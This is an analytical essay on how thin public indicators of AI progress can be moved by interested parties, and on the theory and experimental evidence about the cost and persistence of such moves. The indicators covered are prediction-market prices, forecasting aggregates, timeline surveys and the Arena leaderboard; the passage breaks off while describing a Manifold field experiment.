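# Thin public indicators of AI progress and the incentive to move them

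## The indicators and who gains from moving them

Most people who want to know how fast AI is advancing, or how safe it is, cannot test the systems themselves. They rely on summary numbers, such as the price of a bet on which company will have the best model, a model's rank on a public leaderboard, or the year by which a group of experts expects machines to match human workers. Some of these are thin indicators, public numbers based on so little money, so few votes or so few respondents that one party can shift them.

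Arguments about manipulation often confuse three claims that each need their own evidence: that someone could shift a number, that someone did so deliberately, and that the shift changed people's minds.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market is a venue where people buy and sell contracts on whether an event will happen. On the two big real-money venues, Kalshi and Polymarket, a winning contract pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing, as Sataua explains in *Most Americans oppose election betting* (2026). This payout is why people read the price as a probability. If a contract costs 55 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to get back 70 cents on average, so they have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% has a reason to sell. Ballotpedia's *Prediction markets approach $200 million in settled contracts* gives the usual reading,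 taken from the US derivatives regulator, that a price of 55 cents where the two sides balance means a 55% chance. But that price could reflect the knowledge of thousands of people or the opinions of only two traders.

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disabled its Fable 5 model after the US government put export restrictions on it. A few days later Kalshi published an article giving a 57% chance that access would return before July 1, 67% before July 10 and 75% before July 17. Each later deadline includes the earlier ones, so these prices imply a 10% chance of access returning between July 1 and July 9.

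Manifold, a third venue, runs on play money. This removes most of the financial reason to cheat, but it also lets people move a price for almost no real money.

Whether one trader can push a price depends on how much money stands in the way. Real-money venues keep an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. The gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell is the bid-ask spread. A buyer in a hurry takes the cheapest offers first, then dearer ones, and the price climbs as they go. Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves noticeably. (Manifold relies mainly on an automated market maker instead, a program that always quotes a price and changes it by formula after each trade.)

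Prediction markets differ in how much it costs to move their prices. *When Predictions Become News*, a Free Systems essay on prediction markets and television, gives Kalshi's contract on JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election as an example of a fairly thick market. In December 2025, buying every share offered at 30 to 33 cents would have cost a little over $30,000. Kalshi's contract on the 2028 Ohio Senate race had a much wider spread and far fewer shares on offer that month, so a large price jump would have been cheap to cause.

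Many AI contracts are thinly traded. In June 2026 Polymarket showed $812 of trading, by 23 traders, on whether Amazon would have the best AI model at the end of the year. It also showed $37,727 of liquidity, but any offers far from the current price would do little to stop a small push. A group of five Polymarket contracts on how high the top leaderboard score would climb had drawn $95,000 in total but only $38 in the previous day, according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimate in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* that the median sum accompanying a five-point price move across Polymarket's technology markets in 2024 and 2025 was $8,144.

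Thin markets aren't unique to AI. Sataua cites an analysis of Polymarket's contracts on the 2026 congressional races that found 80% of the markets had fewer than 100 wallets trading.

### Unpaid forecasts and timeline surveys

Metaculus users post probabilities or dates and earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their forecasts into one public number for each question. One long-running question is when a developer will first announce a general AI system that passes a list of tests. Because Metaculus takes no bets, nobody can push the combined forecast up with a large trade. The forecast is thin when few people contribute to it, or when most of them stopped updating long ago.

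A timeline survey is a poll asking when AI will reach a stated milestone. The research group AI Impacts, for example, has repeatedly asked researchers who published at leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The headline result is usually a single year, often the median answer. In a panel of 21 people, the median is the eleventh-earliest answer. Replacing one late answer with an early one moves the median to what used to be the tenth, which could be years earlier if opinions are spread out. Larger surveys are less sensitive to a single answer, but their respondents choose whether to reply, and people with strong views about AI may well reply more often.

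### Crowd leaderboards

A crowd leaderboard is a ranking of AI models computed from many users' votes between pairs of answers. The best-known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. As Willison (2025) describes it, a user submits a prompt, two randomly selected anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. From the wins and losses Arena computes a rating for each model, the Arena score, much as chess federations rate players. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, the expected share of votes it wins against that model is

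1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 400-point lead means winning ten votes for every one lost. A 7-point lead means winning about 51% of the time.

On November 22, 2026, the main text ranking on Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model. Third and fourth place had the same rounded score, and only three points separated sixth place from tenth. On the sub-ranking for software and IT prompts, the leader was one point ahead.

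So nine million votes can still make a thin indicator, if what people look at is who came first. The votes spread over hundreds of models, and new models have had less time to collect them. In the spring of 2026, CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the table, had two Claude models at the top with 1,502 and 1,501 points, each plus or minus 6, on 12,000 to 13,000 votes apiece. Simple arithmetic gives about the same margin. A model that wins half of 12,000 votes has a win rate uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way, and on Arena's scale that comes to six points. A one-point lead is worth roughly 17 votes in 12,000. (This is only approximate, since Arena fits all the scores together.)

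Arena also matters to bettors because it serves as a resolution source, the published figure that decides which side of a bet is paid. Under contract terms from Kalshi, bets pay out on the model with the best "Rank (UB)" at 10 a.m. on a given date. That rank is one plus the number of models that are better by more than the margins of error, so close models share a place. Kalshi then breaks ties by Arena score, by number of votes and finally by release date. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* has a similar rule, except that its last tie-break is alphabetical order, which would put Google ahead of xAI. Both sets of rules start from a rank or score based on votes. The rank Kalshi uses is designed to ignore tiny differences, but the tie-breaks can let one decide the payout.

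### How the numbers reach the public

Until recently, people mostly saw a small market's price only if they went looking for it. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the two big venues signed a series of deals that put their prices into ordinary news.

CNN came first, on December 2. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported that the deal was exclusive and that CNN would not pay for the data. CNN got direct access to Kalshi's data for its newsroom and an on-air ticker for segments that use Kalshi's prices. CNBC followed two days later, with Kalshi data on programmes such as *Squawk Box* from 2026. On January 7, Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) announced that Polymarket's prices would appear across *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's*, MarketWatch and *Investor's Business Daily*. Reuters' *Dow Jones signs deal with Polymarket to add prediction data across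 outlets* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. Fox was next, with what it and Kalshi both called a "sponsored integration". Kalshi (2026) dates the announcement March 17, but Fox Corporation's copy, *FOX to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across FOX News Media* (2026), is dated April 7. CBS News joined in September, in time for the midterm elections.

Kalshi said in the Fox announcement that about 70% of its visitors come to look at the odds and 30% come to trade. Many more people therefore see a price than help set it, even before counting television viewers.

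*How Kalshi infects the news* (Rupar and Legum, 2026) found that by July 2026 CNN had run at least 115 segments featuring Kalshi and CNBC had published 58 articles that did little more than report a Kalshi market. CNBC holds a minority stake in Kalshi and earns money when it brings Kalshi new customers, but at least 22 pieces didn't mention the relationship. One of them, from June 16, reported that Kalshi traders expected Anthropic to restore access to its model quickly. That contract, on Anthropic's dispute with the government, had gone from the exchange to CNBC's site within days.

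Newsletters also report market prices. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* noted that the price of a Polymarket contract on Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation had fallen from 90% to 76% and then risen to 83%, and asked why markets had reacted so little. The question is reasonable if many informed people were trading, but if only a few were, the small reaction may not need an explanation.

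Articles can describe a market more loosely than its contract does. Kalshi's June article gave Claude a 62.4% chance of being the best AI at the end of 2026, and described this as leading the AI race. Under contract terms like the ones above, "best" can mean a model's rank on Arena at a certain hour. Timing is also a problem, as Ibrahim and Zaki point out, because a journalist quotes a price at one moment and the article usually stays the same if the price falls back the next day.

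### Who would want a number moved

There are two reasons to want an indicator to move. One is what people will conclude from it (the perception motive), and the other is having a bet or position that pays if it moves (the profit motive).

People may bet on elections to sway opinion or to make money, and Free Systems recounts an example of each. In 1999 a party office in Berlin emailed members asking them to buy the party's contracts, saying that many citizens took the market for an opinion poll. In 2024 a French trader's huge bets on Donald Trump set off talk of an influence campaign, but the trader had commissioned private polls and seems to have just wanted to win the bet. An outsider who didn't know about the email or the polls would have seen much the same thing in both cases, somebody buying a lot of one side.

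In AI, developers have the most obvious motive to shape perception. Ranking first on Arena the week before a launch or a funding round is free advertising, and it also benefits the company's early investors. A government might want its own country's models to rank high, or want the public to think a restriction on a model will be brief.

It is less obvious which way people who campaign over the speed of AI development would want to move an indicator. A survey that predicts human-level AI within the next few years helps someone arguing for a pause, but it also helps a company raising money and anyone arguing that their country has to get there first. A distant date suits people who think regulation can wait. You can't infer who would have wanted a particular result from whether the predicted date is early or late.

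Bettors are the clearest example of the profit motive. They gain if they push up a contract's price and then sell, or if they influence the source used to resolve the contract. Solflare's listing for one such contract, *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, bars employees of the source and anyone holding material non-public information from trading. That wording doesn't clearly cover an ordinary user who holds the contract and also votes on Arena.

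The venues also benefit, but mostly from attention to the numbers, whichever way they move. CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) argues that press coverage gives the venues visibility and some legitimacy while US regulators and states dispute whether they are financial exchanges or gambling sites.

The perception motive requires only that someone expects the public to be swayed, whether or not it is. Evidence from elections suggests the effects are modest. In field experiments that Free Systems reviews, voters who saw different poll results changed their view of how close the race was, but turnout barely moved. (The essay's author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi.) However, voting is a habit that is hard to change, and opinions about AI may be easier to shift.

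### Four ways a number goes wrong

People tend to call any suspicious number "manipulated", which covers at least four different things.

Someone may trade or vote in order to shift an indicator. This is manipulation in the ordinary sense, and researchers have studied it through market theory, experiments with deliberate trades, and simulations of vote rigging (casting votes to move a model's rank regardless of the quality of the answers). This work can show that a shift is possible and roughly what it takes, but not how often people do it in practice.

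Somebody may instead change the thing the number measures. Anthropic and a handful of US officials could settle the Fable 5 contract by deciding when to restore access, and anyone who knew their plans could bet accordingly. Leaderboards have a milder version of this problem. In an interview quoted by Willison, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the released version of a Llama model ranked lower on Arena because it had not been tuned for it. Even if every vote for a tuned model is sincere, the score can mislead someone who wants to know how capable the released model is.

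People can also move an indicator by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants on a leaderboard, each with a margin of error of six points, and publishes only the best score. On average, that score will be four to five points too high, even if every vote is honest. Private testing, in which developers run unreleased variants without publishing all their scores, makes this selective disclosure possible, and audits are the main evidence on it. News editors also select when they pick one market out of thousands to show on screen.

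The last possibility is that people mistake noise for news when no one is trying to move the indicator. A trader sells because they need cash, a slightly different group of experts answers this year's survey, or a model gains a point overnight. Such movements are common in trading records and repeated surveys, and their cause is hard to tell from the record alone. Ibrahim and Zaki found 44,976 price jumps on Polymarket that came with concentrated one-sided trading. They labelled none of them manipulation, because real news, informed traders and ordinary dealing in a thin market can all produce the same pattern.

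## Theory: what it costs to move a market price and keep it there

Theory can predict the cost of moving a price and when other traders have a reason to reverse the move, but like a trading record, it can't identify a manipulator.

### Buying through an order book

Suppose a contract has 100 shares on offer at 50 cents, 200 at 52 cents and 300 at 55 cents, and the highest offer to buy is 48 cents. If the venue displays the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, it shows 49%. Someone who buys the first 300 shares pays $154 and raises the midpoint to 51.5%, because the cheapest remaining offer is 55 cents. The buyer can then post an offer to buy at 54 cents, which raises the midpoint to 54.5% and costs nothing unless somebody sells to them. If the true chance is 49%, the 300 shares will pay $147 on average, so the expected loss on them is $7.

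Whether the price stays up depends on who posts new offers. Many offers come from market makers, traders who continually quote prices at which they will buy and sell. In Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz's model, published in *Information Markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, eds., 2006), a maker who has just sold shares raises the price because the buyer may know something and because the maker now stands to lose more if the event happens. The increase for this added exposure is p(1 − p)/w per share, where p is the price and w is the maker's wealth. A maker with ten times the wealth therefore raises the price a tenth as much for the same exposure.

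A trader who knows nothing can still move the price, because the market maker can't see why they bought. Ibrahim and Zaki note that prediction markets differ from other signals of crowd opinion in that moving the price has a posted dollar cost. Anyone can calculate that cost by adding up the offers.

### The constant-product rule

An automated market maker has no list of offers to add up, but its formula gives the cost exactly. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, analyse one common formula, the constant-product rule. The program holds a reserve of y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, and its price for a small purchase of "yes" is

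n / (n + y).

When a trader spends x units of currency, the program turns the money into x "yes" shares and x "no" shares. (It can do this safely because one share of each kind always pays exactly one unit between them.) It keeps all the "no" shares and hands over "yes" shares until the product of its two reserves is back to y·n. The "no" reserve is now n + x and the "yes" reserve is smaller, so the price has risen. Solving for the amount that takes the price up to p, and ignoring fees, gives

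x = √(y·n·p/(1 − p)) − n.

With 1,000 shares on each side, the price starts at 50%. A trader can move it to 55% by spending about 106 units, which buys about 201 shares. Moving it from 50% to 90% costs 2,000 units. These costs are proportional to the reserves, so with 10,000 shares on each side, the same moves would cost ten times as much.

The cost also depends on the starting price. If the product of the reserves is the same, raising the price from 10% to 15% costs about 87 units, but raising it from 90% to 95% costs about 1,359, and no amount of money can raise it to 100%. It is therefore fairly cheap to make an unlikely outcome look slightly more likely.

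When Rasooly and Rozzi studied Manifold, it used a generalised version of this rule, which is identical to the original for markets that open at 50%. At the time, $1 bought 100 units of Manifold's currency, so the 106-unit push would have cost about a dollar.

### Money tied up and money lost

The buyer needs 106 units of capital to push the price, and gets 201 shares in return. If the true chance of the event is 50%, those shares will pay about 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is only about 5. The buyer could still lose all 106 units if the event doesn't happen, or gain about 95 if it does.

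| Price after the push | Units spent | Shares bought | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 106 | 201 | 5 |
| 60% | 225 | 408 | 21 |
| 75% | 732 | 1,155 | 155 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |

Pushing a price by 10 points instead of 5 roughly doubles the capital required but quadruples the expected loss, because the buyer gets more shares and overpays by more on each one. Small pushes therefore cost very little in expectation.

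The buyer doesn't have to wait for the event either. If nobody else has traded, they can sell all 201 shares back to the program and recover the full 106 units. If others have already returned the price to 50%, the sale brings in about 95 units, a loss of about 10, and lowers the price to 45%.

Keeping a price up can cost much more than moving it once. Each time other traders bring it back to 50%, pushing it to 55% again takes another 106 units and adds 5 to the expected loss. Twenty rounds would tie up over 2,000 units, with an average total loss of about 100. But someone who only needs the price to look high while a journalist writes an article may need a single round.

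This is why we can learn little about what somebody gave up from a report that they "spent $2,000 to move a market". For someone trading to change perceptions, the expected loss is like the price of an advertisement, and the capital matters mainly if they don't have it. Someone who believes the chance is 60% could make the same trade and expect a profit.

### The argument that manipulation corrects itself

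Other traders can expect to profit by reversing the manipulator's trade. Once the price is at 55%, a "no" share that pays $1 if it wins costs 45 cents but is worth 50. Traders who know this can buy "no" shares until the price is back at 50%. In the example, they would spend about 95 units and expect to make about 5, which is what the manipulator expects to lose.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that this makes prediction markets hard to manipulate and that manipulators can make them more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, develop this argument in a model where the price responds to the combined orders of informed traders and people who trade for other reasons. They add a manipulator with a target price, whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the market price's distance from it. The other traders don't know the target,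 but they know roughly what to expect.

The first result is that the average target has no effect on prices, because the other traders allow for it. If those traders expect a company's supporters to add five points to the price of a contract on its next model, they discount the price by five points, and supporters who add exactly five have no net effect. Supporters who add eight raise the price by three, and if supporters unexpectedly stay away, the price is five points too low.

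The second, more surprising result is that making the manipulator's target more uncertain can raise average accuracy. Informed traders profit from people who trade for bad reasons, including an unpredictable manipulator. The larger potential profit attracts more informed trading and encourages people to do more research. In his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's collection, Hanson says the extra trading can fully offset the added noise if some traders have enough money, or if there are enough traders with limited funds. The extra research would then make the price more accurate than before.

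These are claims about averages over many possible manipulators. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, responds to the worry that oil and coal companies would distort a market on climate change. In it, Hanson accepts that a particular purchase can move a particular price if others think the buyer may know something. This matters a lot for public indicators because a news story quotes one price at one moment. His chapter also describes a case where better average accuracy could do harm. If terrorists pushed prices hardest before their largest attacks, a market might predict attacks better overall and still miss the big ones more often.

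The argument holds only if some traders are better informed than the manipulator, have money to spare, are watching the market, and expect to be paid soon enough for the trade to be worthwhile.

Attention may be the weakest of these in a thin market. A 5-point push in the example leaves a profit of 5 units for whoever corrects it, which on Manifold would have been worth about five cents. A push to 90% leaves 667 units. The cheapest pushes are therefore also the least profitable to correct. Hanson's theory is much more convincing for a market that many professionals watch than for one like Polymarket's Amazon contract, which had 23 traders.

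*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated election market to study the role of money and attention. Each simulated bettor starts with between $100 and $1,000 and repeatedly receives a noisy reading of public opinion. The researchers then add a "whale", a rich bettor with a biased view. The whale moves the price roughly in proportion to its share of all the money in the market. In a wide range of settings, the other bettors soon push the price back, but they take longer when they learn slowly or follow the price instead of their own information. The simulation somewhat favors the argument that markets correct themselves, because every bettor keeps getting fresh evidence about the race.

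### When traders learn from the price itself

Rasooly and Rozzi drop the assumption that somebody knows the true probability. Their traders disagree about it, and each is averse to risk. Traders buy "yes" if they think the event is more likely than the price implies, and "no" if they think it is less likely.

Now an outsider buys "yes" and pushes up the price. The most optimistic traders still want to hold "yes" shares, but fewer of them at the higher price. Traders whose estimates lie between the old price and the new one switch from "yes" to "no". The pessimists buy more "no". These responses all push the price down, so some reversion (later trades undoing an artificial move) always follows if traders keep their opinions.

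After someone pushes a market price, it need not return all the way to its earlier level. In the basic simulation, there are 11 traders with 100 units each, their estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the market starts with 1,000 shares on each side. After a push from 50% to 55%, the traders eventually undo only about 40% of the move. They think the new price is wrong, but betting more against it would expose them to more risk than they want. With 61 traders, who have more money between them, they undo 82% of the move.

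Even when all 11 traders agree that the chance is exactly 50%, they undo only 52% of the push.

The model then lets traders learn from the price. Each trader's new estimate is

λ × price + (1 − λ) × original estimate,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they defer to the market. Take a trader who starts at 40% and has a λ of 0.4. With the price at 50%, they settle on 44%. After someone pushes the price to 55%, they settle on 46%. The push contained no information, but it has moved their opinion by two points, and they will now bet less against it.

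With 11 traders, reversion falls from 40% when nobody learns from the price to 33% when λ is 0.4 and 16% when it is 0.8. At a λ of 1, traders take the market price as their own estimate, so the push does not revert.

The usual argument for prediction markets is that prices contain information an individual lacks, and anyone who accepts this should give the price some weight. But that trust also helps an artificial price move last.

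The model predicts that a push will fade more in markets with more traders, and in markets where traders have an outside estimate to compare with the price. It also predicts faster reversion where people trade more often. (In the field experiments that Rasooly and Rozzi ran to test it, prices also reverted only in part.)

Rasooly and Rozzi also expect very large pushes to be less persistent, because a sudden jump to an odd-looking price won't persuade anyone. They expect a push of a given number of points to last longer in a very high-value market than in a small one, because it costs more to undo and other traders may assume that whoever made such an expensive trade knows something. This contradicts the common view that big markets are safe, although a push there also costs the manipulator much more.

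The disagreement with Hanson is mostly about who the other traders are. If some of them know the answer and have money, they can profit by trading against anyone who pushes the price away from it. But if they are all guessing, and treat the price as one of their better clues, none of them can tell that 55% is wrong.

### Distant AI milestones

The self-correction argument applies poorly to a contract on whether some company will build human-level AI by 2032. It's hard to say who the informed traders would be, because nobody knows the true chance and the people with the best private evidence, staff at the leading developers, may not be allowed to trade on it. Such a market can also go for months without news that clearly favours one side, whereas an election market gets new polls every week.

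There is no agreed outside estimate either. Surveys and forecasting sites publish dates, but they define the milestone differently and their respondents disagree widely. In Rasooly and Rozzi's terms, that should make λ high, since a trader with little other information will rely more on the price. A contract on which company will top a leaderboard next week is different, because anyone can look at the current ranking and see when a price makes no sense.

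A long wait for the payout also discourages traders from correcting a price. Suppose a contract pays out in five years and a safe account earns 4% a year. A 50% chance of a dollar in five years is worth about 41 cents today. A trader certain that the true chance is 50% would pay at most 41 cents for either side, and so would have no reason to buy and hold to the payout at any price between about 41% and 59%. A push from 50% to 55% falls inside that range. The trader could still bet on the price falling back sooner, but would then need someone else to push it down.

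Waiting is also expensive for a manipulator who keeps the shares. Tying up 106 units for five years gives up about 23 units of interest, far more than the expected loss of 5. A long horizon therefore deters people who plan to hold a false price for years, but it does little to deter someone who sells once the headline is out.

Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very long-run markets, such as those ending in 2030, may be relatively easy to manipulate, and they excluded such markets from their main experiment. Prices for distant events also seem to be distorted without manipulation. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, examined a large set of transaction prices and found them reasonably accurate near the end of a market but significantly biased for events further away, with likely events priced too low and unlikely ones too high. A 10%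 price on a remote AI milestone may therefore be too high even if nobody has tried to raise it.

Venues can reduce the waiting problem, though not supply the missing information, by paying interest on open positions, as some large ones now do. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested this in simulations where language models traded over horizons of four days and two years. Prices were less accurate over the longer horizon, but the bias was only 0.72 percentage points. This is some evidence that the waiting problem is smaller than the arithmetic above implies, though a language model trading simulated money may discount delayed payouts less than a person who has other uses for the cash.

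### Moving the figure that decides the bet

A manipulator can also buy the contract quietly, without trying to move its price, and then influence the source used to resolve it. Other traders can then lose even if they are completely right about what the contract is meant to track.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz saw the general problem in 2006. They pointed out that a contract on crime in Baghdad would have to pay according to the reported crime rate, and that people with the means and a motive could push the reported rate away from the true one.

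*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models contracts on the price of an asset such as Bitcoin. A manipulator pays 50 cents for an "up" contract, which pays $1 if the asset finishes above a set level. One ordinary order then reaches the asset market. If it is a purchase, the asset's price rises above the level and she does nothing because her contract will pay anyway. If it is a sale, the price drops below the level, and she buys the asset just before the close to push the price back up. Buying the asset is worthwhile when it adds more to the contract's expected payout than the premium she pays for the asset.

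In the model, she buys the contract only some of the time, because pushing more often would make each push less effective. The market maker in the asset doesn't know whether a late purchase reflects news or a push, and the more often it expects pushes, the less it raises the price after a late purchase.

Ordinary buyers of the contract bear the loss, including those who never trade with her. After anyone buys an "up" contract, the asset's market maker is suspicious of a late purchase of the asset, even a genuine one. The asset's price therefore recovers less after an early sale, and "up" pays out less often. In the worked example by Dai and colleagues, an ordinary buyer still pays 50 cents, but the chance of being paid falls from 50% to 47%.

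Putting the example's values into their formulas shows how little manipulation this takes. The manipulator is behind only about 4% of contract purchases. She also keeps very little of what others lose. About 7% of ordinary buyers' losses becomes her profit and 20% pays for her pushes, while the remaining 73% goes to the market maker on the prediction market, who sells at 50 cents a contract that is now worth less. (The market maker's share depends heavily on the set-up and disappears if two ordinary orders arrive before the close instead of one.)

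Her purchases also make the asset's price less informative, because they replace or dilute those of informed traders. A bet that pays according to a public number can therefore make that number less informative.

Dai and colleagues found a pattern like this in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts between February and April 2026. In the periods with the most suspicious late trading, 821 accounts they identified made $8.2 million, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues selected the accounts by profit, so the figures are not direct evidence of intent.

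Time affects a push on the asset's price differently from a push on the contract's own price. A last-minute push on the asset matters only if its price is already close to the deciding level, and the longer people trade beforehand, the less likely that is. Averaging also weakens a late push. If the contract pays according to the asset's average price over the final 60 seconds, a push during the last ten seconds moves that average only a sixth as far as it moves the price itself.

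The model carries over only partly to bets on a crowd leaderboard. Manipulation also matters most there when the result is close, as it often is among the top AI models. But a voter pays no premium for each vote, and no market maker automatically gives less weight to suspicious votes, so the operator has to find and remove them. Nobody earns money by voting the other way unless they hold the opposite bet.

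## Experiments on moving market prices

Someone who sees a price jump can't tell whether the buyer knew something. Researchers can rule that out by choosing trades at random, so if the price stays up, other traders failed to push it back. Economists have run this kind of test in laboratories, at racetracks and on live prediction markets. Some of the price changes disappeared within minutes, while others were still visible two months later.

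### Laboratory markets

In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment in which some traders had a reason to inflate a price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes how it worked. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. The experimenters told half of the traders one of the two amounts it would not pay and told the rest the other, so the traders collectively had enough information to identify the correct amount. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew in which direction these traders wanted to move the price and allowed for it, so the attempts had little effect.

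This result fits Hanson and Oprea's model, in which traders discount a bias they expect, but it doesn't show whether a price can fool people who only watch it. Oprea, Porter and colleagues tested this in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008) by adding observers who couldn't trade to a laboratory market. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and the observers had to guess which. Some traders earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed a target value, which was unrelated to the asset's true value. These traders tried to shift the price, but Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' guesses became less accurate.

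In a study published in 2013, Deck and colleagues deliberately designed their experiment to favour the manipulators. In each three-minute round, a share was equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. Eight traders each got a private hint that was right two times in three. Pooling the hints gives a good estimate, because the odds double for each extra hint one side has over the other. With five hints for 100 and three for 0, the odds are four to one in favour of 100, so the right price is 80. Forecasters, who saw every offer and trade but got no hints, divided a budget between the two outcomes.

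In one session, a manipulator joined the market in 16 of the 20 rounds. This person knew the true outcome and held a third of all the money, and trading losses didn't reduce their pay. The manipulator earned money only from the forecasters' mistakes, receiving $6.25 for a round in which forecasters put half their budget on the wrong outcome and $12.50 if they put all of it there.

Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price in a round and the right price was 0.69. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so the price was useless as a guide. The extra money in the market doesn't explain the drop, because the correlation was 0.59 when Deck and colleagues gave ordinary traders the same total sum and left the manipulators out. Forecasters who had taken part in an earlier session did no better than guessing. New forecasters did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between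 their investments and the truth.

The manipulators mostly managed this by keeping the price near 50 rather than driving it to a false extreme. They took part in 57% of the trades. The average price was about 8 points from 50 in rounds with a manipulator, compared with about 16 in rounds without one. In one late round, the manipulator accepted so many of the standing offers to buy and sell that the price hardly moved.

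The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, while ordinary traders lost 9% on average. Knowing the answer probably helped them. The fear of losses should deter manipulators, but in this experiment they often lost nothing. However, they placed only 22% of the offers, and the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still contained some information about the truth. The best forecasters relied on that balance and ignored the price, which someone who reads a price in a news story can't do.

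Manipulation failed in the 2006 experiment and succeeded in the later one, but the two differed in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered most. In the earlier experiment, the biased traders always wanted a higher price. In the later one, the manipulator might want a higher or lower price, and the other traders didn't know whether a manipulator was present. The earlier manipulators also paid for their own losses, and there were several of them, so each had a reason to leave the expensive trading to the others. The later manipulators worked alone and had a lot of money that they didn't mind losing.

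In Hanson's theory, manipulators attract better-informed traders. This could not happen in Deck's later experiment, because each trader had a fixed sum and one hint. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of a thin market that nobody else will join, but a poor model of a presidential election market. Deck and colleagues also ran only one session per condition, so the 0.02 comes from one group of eight traders and four people who took turns as manipulator. Another group might have resisted manipulation better.

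Whether an attempt to move a price misleads people can also depend on when they check it. Deck and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz, who added a robot trader that bought early and sold late regardless of price. When the asset was worth little and some traders knew it, the robot raised the average price during trading but had no significant effect on the final price. A quote from halfway through trading might therefore have misled a reader, but the final price would not have.

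### Horses and a presidential election

Laboratory markets last minutes and involve abstract questions, so it makes sense to test manipulation in a real market too. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, did this at racetracks, where the odds on a horse depend on how much money people have bet on it. He placed a bet of $500 or $1,000, which visibly changed the odds, and then cancelled it. He also tracked a second horse that had similar odds before the bet. After he cancelled, any remaining difference between the two horses' odds had to come from bettors who had reacted to his bet.

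The remaining difference was close to zero. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the cancellations came about 12 minutes after the bets and that the effect seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

Camerer's explanation changed, however. In a working paper with the same title, Camerer (1996) concluded that bettors hadn't mistaken the bets for information. By 1998 he thought that some bettors had inferred something from the bets and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. An average effect of zero can therefore include quite a few bettors who were misled. It is also hard to fool bettors at racetracks for long, since races are frequent and bettors probably have similar ideas of what the odds on a given horse should be.

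Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, describe a test on an exchange much closer to today's prediction markets. Before the 2000 presidential election, one of them made a series of random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa with a $500 limit per investor. One of the exchange's two markets on the race paid out on the candidate with the most votes, and the other paid according to the candidates' vote shares.

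The 15 bets were placed over 11 trading sessions, roughly ten days apart. Seven sessions involved one of the two markets and four involved both. The bets totaled $3,116, or about 2% of all trading in the two markets. A digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index determined which party to buy. The trades took place late in the evening, when few people were watching and nobody could easily check whether there had been news. A typical bet in the vote-share market was almost twice an average day's trading.

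On average, the price rose by 4% in the first half hour, which would be two cents on a 50-cent contract. Half of the increase was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. Pushes made late in the campaign or in both markets at once took about a day to fade. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that other traders may have taken bets in both markets more seriously because a person with real inside knowledge would buy in both.

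The second market also let them check what other traders believed. If traders had thought the pushes came from somebody who knew something about the election, they should have changed their prices in the untouched market too. Those prices moved by only about half a percent, which could easily be chance, and the move was gone within 45 minutes. So the traders seem to have treated most of the pushes as noise.

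Rhode and Strumpf's results are good evidence that a deliberate price move in a closely watched election market fades quickly, but 11 sessions are too few to rule out a small lasting effect. After two hours, the average price was still about 2% too high, which Rhode and Strumpf could no longer distinguish from zero.

### 817 markets on Manifold

In a 2004 review, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz wrote that attempts at manipulation hadn't had "much of a discernible effect on prices, except during a short transition phase". Rasooly and Rozzi also expected a lot of reversion, and chose a sample large enough to detect a gap that had shrunk by 70% in a week. The sample turned out to be much larger than they needed.

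Between December 2023 and April 2024, researchers randomly assigned each of 817 markets on Manifold to one of three groups with equal probability. They bought "yes" in one group until the price had risen by 5 points, bought "no" in another until it had fallen by 5 points, and left the third alone. Many of the markets were about AI and how fast it would develop, while others were about elections, the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, sport, the Oscars and inflation. The researchers recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

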